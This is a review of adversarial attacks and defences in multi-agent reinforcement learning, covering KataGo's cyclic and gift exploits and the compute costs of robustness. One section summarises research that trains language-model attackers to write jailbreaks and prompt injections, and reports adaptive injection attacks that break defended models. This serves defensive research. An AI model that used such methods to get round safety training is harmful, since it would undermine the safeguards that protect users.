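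Teams trained with MADDPG withstood disturbed actions better than teams trained with MAPPO or HAPPO, but did worse when their observations were disturbed. Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG's advantage comes from the random noise it adds to actions throughout training, which gives the agents practice with imperfect actions.

Performance without disturbances correlated with performance under mild ones, but the correlation weakened as the disturbances became more damaging. Developers can therefore prepare for small faults largely by training a better team, but this is not enough for serious attacks.

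Training settings such as learning rates strongly affected robustness. Li and colleagues raised the robustness of undefended agents by an average of 35 percent by choosing the best settings for each task. The same settings improved the robustness of the ERNIE defence by 66 percent. The first figure is probably somewhat too high, because they chose the settings partly for their robustness. But the effect is large enough that, when defences are compared, one may look better only because its developers tuned it more carefully.

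### Language models that attack and defend

Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train attacking and defending language models together. Some attackers write jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get help that the defender should refuse. Others use prompt injection, which hides instructions in something the defender reads, such as a web page or an email. After training, the defenders usually resist unfamiliar attacks better than before, but some attacks still succeed most of the time.

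*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make it more deceptive, and the defender answers it. Another model then judges whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Some of the requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing them, so it can't win by refusing everything.

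The defender's answers are provably safe at a Nash equilibrium, assuming that a plain refusal always scores zero and that a negative score means an unsafe answer. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any request led to a negative average score, the attacker would switch to it, so the two would not be in equilibrium. The argument is sound, but "safe" means safe according to the judge, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

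The experiments included three attack methods that were not used in training and that adjust their requests to the defender's replies. All three succeeded less often against the trained models. Against a 14-billion-parameter model, an attack that keeps refining a single request succeeded 22 percent of the time before the training and 11 percent after it. An attack that plans a conversation over several turns still succeeded 66 percent of the time after the training, down from 76 percent.

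Training the attacker and defender together also produced more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86 percent of its attacks relied on the same tactic. When both kept learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent. A defender trained only on a fixed set of attacks resisted those almost perfectly but did worse on unfamiliar ones.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, argue that a single model learns poorly as both attacker and defender because the two goals pull its weights in opposite directions. They alternate between training a separate attacker and defender, and report that the defender generalizes to unseen attacks while remaining helpful. They also prove a stronger safety result, which applies to every answer the defender might give rather than to the average over answers. This result also holds only at an equilibrium,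 and they acknowledge that finding an exact one is generally infeasible for language models.

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies joint training to models that use tools over several steps. The attacker constructs the whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs. The defender makes several attempts, each scored for safety and for completing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score.

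This reward has a flaw that also appeared in the cart task of Reddi and colleagues. The attacker gets the highest reward when every attempt at a task fails, but the defender learns by comparing its attempts, so it learns nothing when they are all equally bad. Wang and colleagues therefore weight training toward tasks on which the defender's results vary. They report that the defender became more robust on publicly available safety benchmarks and kept its general abilities.

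In the largest effort of this kind, OpenAI trained an attacker against many defending models, because training against one often left it with a narrow range of attacks (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The company then used the attacker's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When tested on attacks, datasets and an entire area of work kept out of that training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and up to 89 percent in some tests. In a separate test, where the attacker could repeatedly query GPT-5.6 and adjust its attacks, it succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by people, after the researchers corrected one grading error.

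The company ran these evaluations itself, and Wallace and colleagues do not report the hardest test, which would be to train the attacker's weights further against the finished GPT-5.6. The attacker could adapt its messages to that model, but the human-written attacks were aimed at earlier models. An attacker retrained against GPT-5.6 might do considerably better, as the attackers in Laser Tag did when they kept training.

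Training on simulated attacks may not protect a model from attacks that adapt to its defence. *SecPO* (2026) tested three adaptive prompt injection attacks on Meta-SecAlign, which was trained this way and which the paper describes as the best-defended model until then. The most successful attack broke it 94 percent of the time. Against a new model that combined adversarial training with a different training objective, the highest success rate was 13 percent.

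## Three defences tested in Go

The simulated robots that fell over when their opponent lay on the floor were not very good at their games, which might explain why they lost. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for programs that play Go better than any human. They trained new attackers against each defence.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

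Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should favour the defender. The victim plays far above human level on average, and the attacker can only place a stone on a legal point or pass. Go is also zero-sum, so a perfect player would be both the strongest possible and impossible to exploit. Making a Go program more robust therefore doesn't have to weaken it against ordinary opponents. The researchers also knew which attack to prepare for, and it is simple enough that a person can explain to a beginner how to avoid it.

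### KataGo and the cyclic attack

The defences build on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which learns by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the most promising continuations and corrects the network's first estimates. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. More visits make KataGo stronger, so an attacker's win rate is hard to interpret without the victim's visit count. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 version needs only 64 visits to be superhuman.

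Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked a frozen KataGo network from June 2022. Their attacker could run the victim's network on any position but could not read its weights. Anyone who downloads the program has at least this much access. The attacker is a smaller Go network that also searches before it moves. In self-play, a Go program can use its own network to predict the opponent's replies during search. The attacker uses the victim's network instead, because it needs to find moves that only this victim would answer badly.

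An attacker that starts with random weights almost never beats KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained theirs against early, weak versions of the program. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later they gave the victim more search visits. The attacker could also learn from games it lost, because KataGo's training method makes the network predict things besides the winner, such as who will own each point on the board.

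The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

An attacker trained against the victim with this rule learned to exploit a weakness that is harder to fix. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human in KataGo's position would capture the small group inside the ring first. KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

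This cyclic attack won 97 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Most amateurs beat the attacker, so it must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the attack from the game records. He used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, each playing with 100,000 visits. Other people have since beaten several more Go programs this way. The weakness therefore affects more than one network, and a lack of skill in the programs cannot explain it.

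### How Tseng and colleagues judged a defence

The study used three standards of robustness. An agent is human-robust if opponents can't lead it into game-losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. It is robust in training compute if an attacker needs a lot of computation to learn to beat it. It is robust in inference compute if extra search quickly makes it safe. The benchmark for this last standard is how much extra search the agent needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

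The table gives the results for attackers that trained against the defended victims. The attackers always used 600 visits.

| Defence | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic, fine-tuned | 65,536 | 27% |
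| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, fine-tuned | 4,096 | 75% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, fine-tuned | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker of the series | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
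| Vision transformer | Cyclic, fine-tuned | 65,536 | 78% |

### Practice from hand-made positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defence. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games has started from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack is already under way. KataGo plays both sides from there, so the training involves no attacker. The share was 0.08 percent at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other ways to arrange the ring. Wu kept it small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

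The defence worked against the attack it was designed for. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo version with only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker against that version, it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent of 40 games at 100,000 visits. The fine-tuned attacker still used a ring, but in a slightly different way.

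Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions that had trained on such positions for longer. They report that fine-tuning raised the cyclic attacker's win rate from 0 back to 92 percent, using 8 percent as much compute as the defence. They give no visit count for the 92 percent figure, which is higher than any of their results for cyclic attackers at 4,096 visits or more. At 4,096 visits, their first fine-tuned attacker won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version.

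To find a different kind of attack, they also took an early copy of the original attacker, saved before it had learned to use the ring, and trained it against the December 2023 version. This produced the gift attack, in which the victim needlessly offers two stones for capture. The victim could normally capture one stone back at once, but in the position the attacker has set up, that would recreate an earlier position, which Go's superko rule forbids to prevent endless repetition. One of the attacker's groups, which had seemed lost, then survives, and the victim loses the game.

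The gift attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but its win rate dropped sharply above about 1,000 visits because the trap is only a few moves deep and a longer search finds it. The mistake is still odd, since KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, and the gift would gain nothing even without that rule. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, although the attacker rarely set them up against those networks. The weakness had probably existed for some time, and training on rings did not fix it.

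In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the first fine-tuned cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91 to 0 percent. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another cyclic attacker against the May version. This attacker built a larger, oblong ring and won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. It was still improving when they stopped its training to save compute.

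This attacker also did better than the earlier one against the December version, winning 35 percent of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27 percent. The earlier attacker may therefore have made the December version look safer than it was. A better attacker can account for at least part of the difference between the two cyclic attackers' win rates, so those rates don't show that KataGo became easier to beat between December and May.

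Pelrine could also beat the December version by hand. He needed more than 20 attempts to copy the first new cyclic attack successfully against a victim with 512 visits, but copied the attack with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. Pelrine's gift attack worked against a victim with one visit but failed at 256 and 512, because the victim must rate the gift highly without searching far enough to detect the danger.

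### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's own defence used few adversarial games and relied on people to supply the positions. Tseng and colleagues' second defence trained the victim against actual attackers and used far more adversarial games. They started with the June 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, they trained the victim until its results against the current attacker stopped improving, then froze the victim and fine-tuned the attacker against it.

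During the victim's training, 18 percent of games were against the attacker. The rest were self-play, which was meant to preserve the victim's general skill, but it still lost some of that skill. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network won 66 percent of games against the final victim, which was still clearly superhuman.

In each round, the new victim soon won more than 95 percent of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, and it usually beat all the earlier attackers too. The training did not go in circles as it does in matching pennies, probably in part because the victim's training data still contained games from every earlier round. The attackers' data did not go back that far, but later attackers also beat earlier victims.

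The victims improved, but the final one was still vulnerable. After the ninth round, Tseng and colleagues trained one last attacker, which won 59 percent of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim with more than 512 visits. The attacker also won 36 percent of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which used the other defence and which the attacker had not played in training. The two defences seem to have left some of the same weaknesses.

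Every attacker in the series used a ring, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, because someone who knows how to beat one of the attacks can beat the others. The victims apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what all the rings have in common.

Some earlier victims seemed safer than the final one, because the attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their victims at 16 or more visits. But the last attacker beat every victim, even when the victims used much more search. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck improving the first trick that worked a little. A developer who stopped after round five and relied on that round's attacker would have overestimated how safe the victim was.

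The last attacker had learned from a series of victims that an outsider could not access. To imitate an outsider, Tseng and colleagues went back to the early copy of the original attacker and trained it against the final victim alone. With less than 5 percent of the victim's compute, this attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. It found a more complicated ring attack, in which it leaves many of its own stones open to capture while the victim connects the ring in the wrong place.

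The attacker searched slightly more than the victim in these games (600 visits against 512), but this is not why it won. Even without search, the attacker won 13 percent of games against the victim at 512 visits, although it plays ordinary Go badly.

At 4,096 visits, however, the outsider won only 4 percent of games, and its win rate had stopped improving. Another outsider, which started from the finished cyclic attacker, won 91 percent at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096. The original KataGo had lost 97 percent of games to its attacker at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds gave the victim some protection when it could search for longer. They made the weakness harder for an outsider to find but did not remove it, since the last attacker of the series still won often at 65,536 visits.

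It is unclear how much harder the attackers' task became. The original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for a long time before it suddenly began to beat victims with many visits. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether the new attackers had reached their limit or would have made a similar jump with more training.

### A different kind of network

The third defence replaces the convolutional network with a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models. KataGo and the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks mostly use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points and pass it on layer by layer. Wu suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails when the group forms a large ring. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

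Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images, and trained the new network from scratch by self-play. It was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search. They estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and became superhuman at 65,536. It won two of three games against professional players.

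The original cyclic attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the attacker won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine beat the transformer by hand at the same visit count and found it the easiest of the defended programs to beat. Counting the original attacker's training, the attack took more than four times as much compute as the transformer had, because the transformer's training was short.

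Tseng and colleagues think a transformer with more than this one's 16 layers is unlikely to do better, because the problem also appears on small boards, where information has less distance to travel. They built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black could win by exploiting a ring. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's winning chance at 80 percent on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to about 2 percent. The transformer also became more vulnerable to the original attacker as training made it stronger at ordinary Go.

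Because convolutional networks are not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play got stuck in a local equilibrium, as Gleave and colleagues had suggested for the robots. Tseng and colleagues did not test this by training a network another way.

Later work suggests that self-play isn't the whole explanation either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They trained both on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. Using 24 recorded games of the original cyclic attacker, they estimated that the attack would succeed 70 percent of the time against the convolutional network and 24 percent against the mixed one.

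The convolutional network had the weakness even though it was trained on human games. Large rings in danger of capture are presumably rare in both human games and self-play, so training on either would teach a network little about them. The mixed network's better result suggests that the design matters somewhat. But recorded games of an old attacker are an easy test, and KataGo's own networks had also learned to withstand that attacker before new attackers beat them.

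### A fixed attack and a new one

Tseng and colleagues show that a Go program can learn to resist a known attack using few resources, either from KataGo's hand-made positions or through the nine rounds of training. Neither method protected the victim from a newly trained attacker, and training one usually took a small fraction of the compute used to train the victim. None of the victims met the standard of human robustness, since an amateur could have avoided all of these losses. Extra search helped against some attackers, but to beat the strongest ones the victims needed more search than they needed to beat copies of themselves.

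These results come from one game and one family of training methods. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Go favours the defender in the ways that Tseng and colleagues list, but a ring that spans much of the board may be especially hard for a neural network to judge.

The study also does not settle whether a much larger collection of attacks would be enough. The victims in the nine rounds kept what they had learned about earlier attackers, but they met only one new attacker per round, and all of the attackers used variations on the ring. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more adversarial training could raise the compute needed to exploit KataGo to an impractical level, because their second attack needed more compute for each percentage point of its win rate than the first.

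Collecting more attacks requires a way to find them with less compute, since training the attackers used most of the compute in the nine rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes MADRID, which searches directly for varied situations in which an agent plays badly. It doesn't train an attacker and works with any type of agent. Such a method might supply starting positions for KataGo's training, but it would not show whether an opponent could steer a real game into them. Pelrine often failed at that step when trying to copy the attacks.

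Other training methods might find weaknesses like the ring on their own. Tseng and colleagues mention PSRO, which adds new opponents each round, and DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego by approximating an equilibrium. Stratego has a far larger game tree than Go, so Go's size alone does not rule out such methods.

Another possible defence is to keep training the victim while people attack it. All the attackers here trained against frozen networks. KataGo's 2024 update shows that new training can disable a particular attacker within a few months, and a program that updated faster might stop an attacker before it learned to win. But faster updates, like the delay that population training caused in Laser Tag, would help little against an attacker with its own copy of the program.

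### KataGo's transformers of 2026

KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. According to its training site, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and self-play in the main training run began switching to them in late August. The developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones.

The site's strength ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they can't show whether the new networks are also harder to exploit. A weakness that all of these networks share, and that none exploits, would not affect the ratings.

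The failure of the 2024 transformer is a reason for caution, but that network was trained much less and never from KataGo's special starting positions. The main run had used positions with rings since 2022, so the new networks may benefit from both a transformer and a form of adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues did not test that combination, and there appears to be no published attempt to train an attacker against the new networks.

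## What robustness costs

Defending a victim can worsen its play when nobody attacks (its nominal performance) and require extra computation. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go had both effects. The final victim lost 66 percent of its games against the KataGo network it started from, and the defence added about 6,600 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) to the 21,700 that had gone into that network.

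To measure the loss of nominal performance, researchers need to compare the defended victim with an undefended one. Both victims should face the same ordinary opponents or partners, or play each other, with the same amount of computation for each decision. The comparison also has to cover the whole task. In the work of Kuutti and colleagues, the driving victim that never crashed had learned to stay 585 metres behind the car in front, so counting only collisions would have missed the loss of performance.

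Ideally, the undefended victim also gets as much training computation as the whole defence used, because the defender could have spent it on ordinary training. Tseng and colleagues compared their final victim with an undefended network that had received 23 percent less computation. If that network had made up the difference with more self-play, it would presumably have won more than 66 percent of the games.

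The reported computation should include training the victim and every attacker the defender trained, even those that failed. The best unit depends on which resource is scarce. With a fast simulator this is usually processor time, and with real robots it is the number of steps in the environment. Some defences also need more computation for every decision after deployment. In the food game, the voting agent of Sun and colleagues computed 28 choices at each step to take one action.

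### When the loss of performance is unavoidable

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy has the best possible worst case and gives up only the chance to exploit weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium policy only breaks even on average against a player who favours rock, while always playing paper would win. An agent that mostly meets weak players may miss such wins.

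Tseng and colleagues likewise say that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and robust performance. Their victim still became weaker, so the cause must lie in how it was trained. In preliminary experiments, they found that a network often lost much of its strength when at least 20 percent of its training data came from games against the attacker. With 5 percent or less, it learned to resist the attack more slowly, so they chose about 10 percent. They also simplified the self-play games, for example by using a single set of rules and leaving out handicap games. Some of the lost strength may come from these changes rather than from the adversarial games.

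In a team, robustness can reduce reward in the absence of an attack, even with perfect training. Suppose an agent can either trust its partner or act cautiously. Trust gives a reward of 10 if the partner is honest and 0 if it is hostile, while caution gives 6 either way. If an attacker controls the partner with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected reward from trust is $10(1-\varepsilon)$ in the worst case. This is more than 6 when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.4, so the robust choice is the same as the ordinary one and loses no reward. Above 0.4, the robust choice is caution, which gives 4 less than trust when the partner is honest.

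A defender who assumes a budget above 0.4 loses 4 points when nobody attacks, while one who assumes a budget below 0.4 loses 6 points if the attacker has full control. No policy avoids both losses. An agent that trusts with probability $q$ earns $6+4q$ with an honest partner and $6(1-q)$ with a hostile one, so each extra point earned with an honest partner reduces earnings with a hostile one by 1.5 points. A defender who knows nothing about the budget could set $q$ to 0.4, which limits the loss to 2.4 points in both cases.

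Whether overestimating or underestimating the attacker's budget is worse depends on the reward for caution. If that reward is $c$, a team can lose $10-c$ by overestimating the budget and $c$ by underestimating it. In robot sumo, Liu and colleagues found that underestimating the attacker did more harm, which favoured training for a high budget. Training that way would be wrong for a team whose reward for caution is only 3, because it would lose 7 points through unnecessary caution and only 3 through misplaced trust.

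### Losses in experiments

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) measures what agents lose by preparing for a changed environment. Distributionally robust training makes agents plan for the worst transition probabilities within a set distance, or radius, of those in training. The experiment has no attacker; the researchers change the environment's transitions, and all the agents keep following the policies they learned.

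In the test game, each of four agents chooses a safe or a risky action. Risky actions can earn more, but they can also lead the team into a trap. If a fraction $\rho$ of the agents take the risk, the probability of falling into the trap is $(0.6+\sigma)\rho$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the shift. If all four take the risk, the team avoids the trap 40 percent of the time with no shift, and never with a shift of 0.4. If all four play safe, the team never falls into the trap, whatever the shift.

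The table gives the average return and its spread for different training radii.

| Radius assumed in training | Return with no shift | Return with a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 0.366 ± 0.444 | 0.037 ± 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 ± 0.236 | 0.214 ± 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 ± 0.139 | 0.254 ± 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 ± 0.112 | 0.262 ± 0.137 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 ± 0.119 | 0.257 ± 0.140 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 ± 0.122 | 0.259 ± 0.138 |

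Without a shift, robust training lowered the return from 0.366 to about 0.33–0.35, a loss of 5 to 9 percent. With the large shift, it raised the return from 0.037 to 0.254 at a radius of 0.2. Increasing the radius further barely changed the return, so overestimating the shift did little harm here, unlike in the trust example.

In a version of the test with more evaluation games, robust training lowered the score by 0.054 without a shift (0.392 to 0.338) and raised it by 0.214 with the large shift (0.063 to 0.277). On those figures, robust training improves the average score if the large shift occurs in more than about one deployment in five.

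These numbers are rough. The game lasts two steps, and Ghosh and colleagues trained each method only three times. The performance loss without a shift is much smaller than the spread between results, so it could be zero or several times larger. The gain under the large shift is more convincing. The researchers also replaced their algorithm's equilibrium computation with four separate learners to save time, so the experiment does not test the method they prove guarantees for.

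*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a defence against false observations barely reduced performance when there was no attack. Four robots share a small grid and one policy network, and each must reach its goal while seeing only the squares around it. The attacker slightly alters each robot's observations. No robot is hostile, but one deceived robot can block the others.

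| Training | Robots reaching their goals, no attack | Under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| Against false observations | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| The same, then fine-tuned with random noise | 95.0% | 77.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, the first defence lowers performance without an attack by one percentage point, but the results show a gain of about one point. Either difference is too small to matter. The fine-tuning in the last row rewards the network for keeping its preferred action when random noise is added to its input. When Ahmed applied the same idea in a separate step after training, performance without an attack collapsed. The drop in performance without an attack therefore depended on how the defence was trained as well as on how much protection it gave.

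Stronger attacks can make training more demanding in both respects. Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (*Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, 2020) trained a single agent to land a spacecraft while an attacker disturbed its two engine controls. One attacker had a limit on the sum of the two disturbances, and the other had a limit on their combined length as a vector. With a limit of 1, the first could shift both controls by 0.5 each, and the second could shift both by about 0.7 each.

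Training against the weaker attacker left the reward without an attack unchanged at 2.21 and raised the reward under attack from 0.74 to 2.39. Training against the stronger one lowered the reward without an attack to 1.74 and took twice as long to settle, about 9,000 episodes instead of 4,500. On Tan and colleagues' scale, a reward between 1 and 2.5 means the craft lands but keeps its engine running.

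In some cases, robust training has improved nominal performance. Tessler and colleagues found that their action-robust agents beat ordinary ones even without disturbances, and Guo and colleagues reported that victims trained with *PATROL* played better even when nobody attacked them. These gains mean that ordinary training had not reached the best possible nominal performance. Attacks may help by pushing an agent into situations it would otherwise rarely see, but better tuning of ordinary training might have closed the gap without them.

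A loss of nominal performance doesn't guarantee protection from attacks. For example, the teams trained with ROMANCE lost more performance without an attack than they gained under one.

### What the defender pays in computation

Training the attackers often takes more compute than training the victim they are meant to improve. With a population of $n$ opponents, Czempin and Gleave had to fully train $n+1$ agents. With 80 opponents in Laser Tag, this came to about 2 billion steps, compared with 25 million for self-play.

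The comparison is less extreme in Simple Push, where the two players have different roles, so self-play already trains two agents. A population of two opponents requires training three agents, or 50% more. The opponents can also train in parallel on separate machines, so training time grows more slowly than total computation. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided the extra steps by dividing a fixed amount of training among their attackers.

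In Go, the attack stage took 18 times as much compute as the defence stage, with 5,114 GPU-days for the attackers and 282 for the victims. The attackers' total includes the last attacker, which no victim trained against. Excluding it lowers the ratio to about 15, and then adding the original cyclic attacker, which the first defended victim trained against, raises it to about 22.

The victim learned to beat a known attacker in 8 to 85 GPU-days per round, while finding the next successful attack took 238 to 1,195 GPU-days. A defence that needs many different attacks therefore depends mainly on how much compute the defender needs to find them.

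The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in single-agent training. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, note that alternating between training an agent and training an attacker that falsifies its observations doubles the number of environment steps.

The next table compares the total resources needed to train with several defences and without them. The units differ, so the figures are only a rough guide.

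| Defence | What is counted | Multiple of undefended training |
|---|---|---|
| 80 opponents in Laser Tag | Training steps of all agents | 81 |
| 2 opponents in Simple Push | Training steps of all agents | 1.5 |
| Alternating training against false observations | Steps in the environment | 2 |
| Nine rounds in Go, including the original attacker | GPU-days | 1.3 |
| MIR3 in the robot swarm | Time per round of training | 1.03 |

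The nine rounds of adversarial training in Go seem to take little compute only because KataGo's self-play had used so much. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch took 563 GPU-days, and adding the 6,600 GPU-days used for the nine rounds would have multiplied its total compute by almost 13.

Czempin and Gleave argue that spending a lot of computing power on robustness is often acceptable, because defenders tend to have more of it than casual attackers. Once self-play has converged, more self-play usually brings no benefit, so a developer with spare computing power may as well use it to train opponents. This is reasonable for a company protecting one valuable agent, but less so for a researcher who has to train dozens.

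### The attacker's cost as a share of the defender's

A defence that doesn't stop every attack can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks require too much compute. Tseng and colleagues measure this by the least compute an attacker needs to win a chosen share of games while using no more compute per move than the victim. Dividing that amount by the compute that went into the victim allows comparisons between games and between kinds of hardware.

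The relative figure for winning half the games is never more than 100 percent, because anyone could repeat the victim's training and produce an equally good player. A figure close to 100 percent would mean that exploiting the victim is no easier than matching it. At 5 percent, an attacker can exploit the victim with a twentieth of the defender's resources.

The table shows the compute used to train five attackers in Go. Each attacker's total includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from, which the last column excludes.

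| Victim | Victim's GPU-days | Attacker | Attacker's total | Share of the victim's | Attacker's final stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Gift | 1,865 | 6% | about 1,700 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | Cyclic, larger ring | 3,671 | 9% | 293 |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | 28,296 | Last of the series | 7,337 | 26% | 1,005 |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | 28,296 | Separately trained | 1,401 | 5% | about 1,240 |
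| Vision transformer | 563 | Cyclic, fine-tuned | 2,632 | 467% | 409 |

The attackers were not equally successful. The separately trained one, for instance, almost never won once the final victim had 4,096 visits.

The transformer result shows why these shares can mislead. Its figure of 467 percent is above the benchmark of 100, but Kellin Pelrine found this victim the easiest to beat by hand. The attacker's total is high because it includes the 2,223 GPU-days used to train the original cyclic attacker to beat a network that took much more compute to train. Researchers can measure only the compute a particular attack used, so every figure is an upper limit on the minimum an attacker needs.

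The compute an attacker needs also depends on what it already has. Someone who starts with the earlier cyclic attacker needs only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7 percent of the victim's compute, to beat the May 2024 version of KataGo. A person who has seen the winning games may be able to copy the attack without training anything. An attacker with the victim's weights can win half the games without training by using a copy of the victim to play.

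The attacker's training as a share of the victim's also depends on how much the defender trains, whether or not that training gives any protection. In Laser Tag, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps to beat a self-play victim, less than 60 percent of the victim's training. Using a population of 80 nearly doubled the attacker's training but multiplied the defender's by 81, so the share fell below 1.5 percent. Judged by the share alone, the defence made the victim about 40 times easier to exploit, even though the attacker needed almost twice as much training to beat it.

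A developer can judge whether a defence is worthwhile by comparing the extra training it requires of the defender with the extra training it forces on the attacker. In Laser Tag, the defender trained for 2 billion additional steps to make an attacker train for at most 15 million more, which is over 130 defender steps for each extra attacker step. The defence may still be worthwhile if the attacker can play only a limited number of games, a limit this comparison does not take into account.

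Longer search by the victim also increases the compute an attacker needs. Beating the final victim of the nine rounds at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much compute as beating it at 256, largely because each training game required more compute. But the defender then has to run the extra search in every game it plays, while the attacker only has to train once.

### Attempts to lower the bill

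The most direct way to reduce compute is to train attackers more efficiently. In the fourth round in Go, the attacker first practised against a half-trained version of the victim. Tseng and colleagues later concluded that they could probably have skipped this step, which used 420 of the round's 1,195 GPU-days. In later rounds, they started with the finished victim and very little search.

Stopping an attacker's training early saves compute, but the victim may then learn nothing useful from that attacker. Tseng and colleagues limited attacker training in several later rounds and were unsure whether the resulting weak attackers helped the victims. They suggest latent adversarial training as an alternative, which disturbs the activations inside the victim's network directly instead of searching for a sequence of moves that has the same effect. However, the victim may learn to resist disturbances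 that no opponent could cause.

Ahmed avoided having to train an attacker by calculating false observations directly from a network's gradients. He computed some of them against a frozen copy of the undefended policy and mixed them into the training data. In early experiments, he had computed these attacks against the policy as it learned, and the policy soon stopped exploring and settled on nearly fixed actions. He also searched for the small change to the input that most altered the current policy's choice of action, and added a penalty that trained the policy to reduce the difference. The attacks used in training, like the gradient-based attacks in the final tests, are designed only to change a robot's next action. An attacker trained to make the team fail over a whole episode might do more damage.

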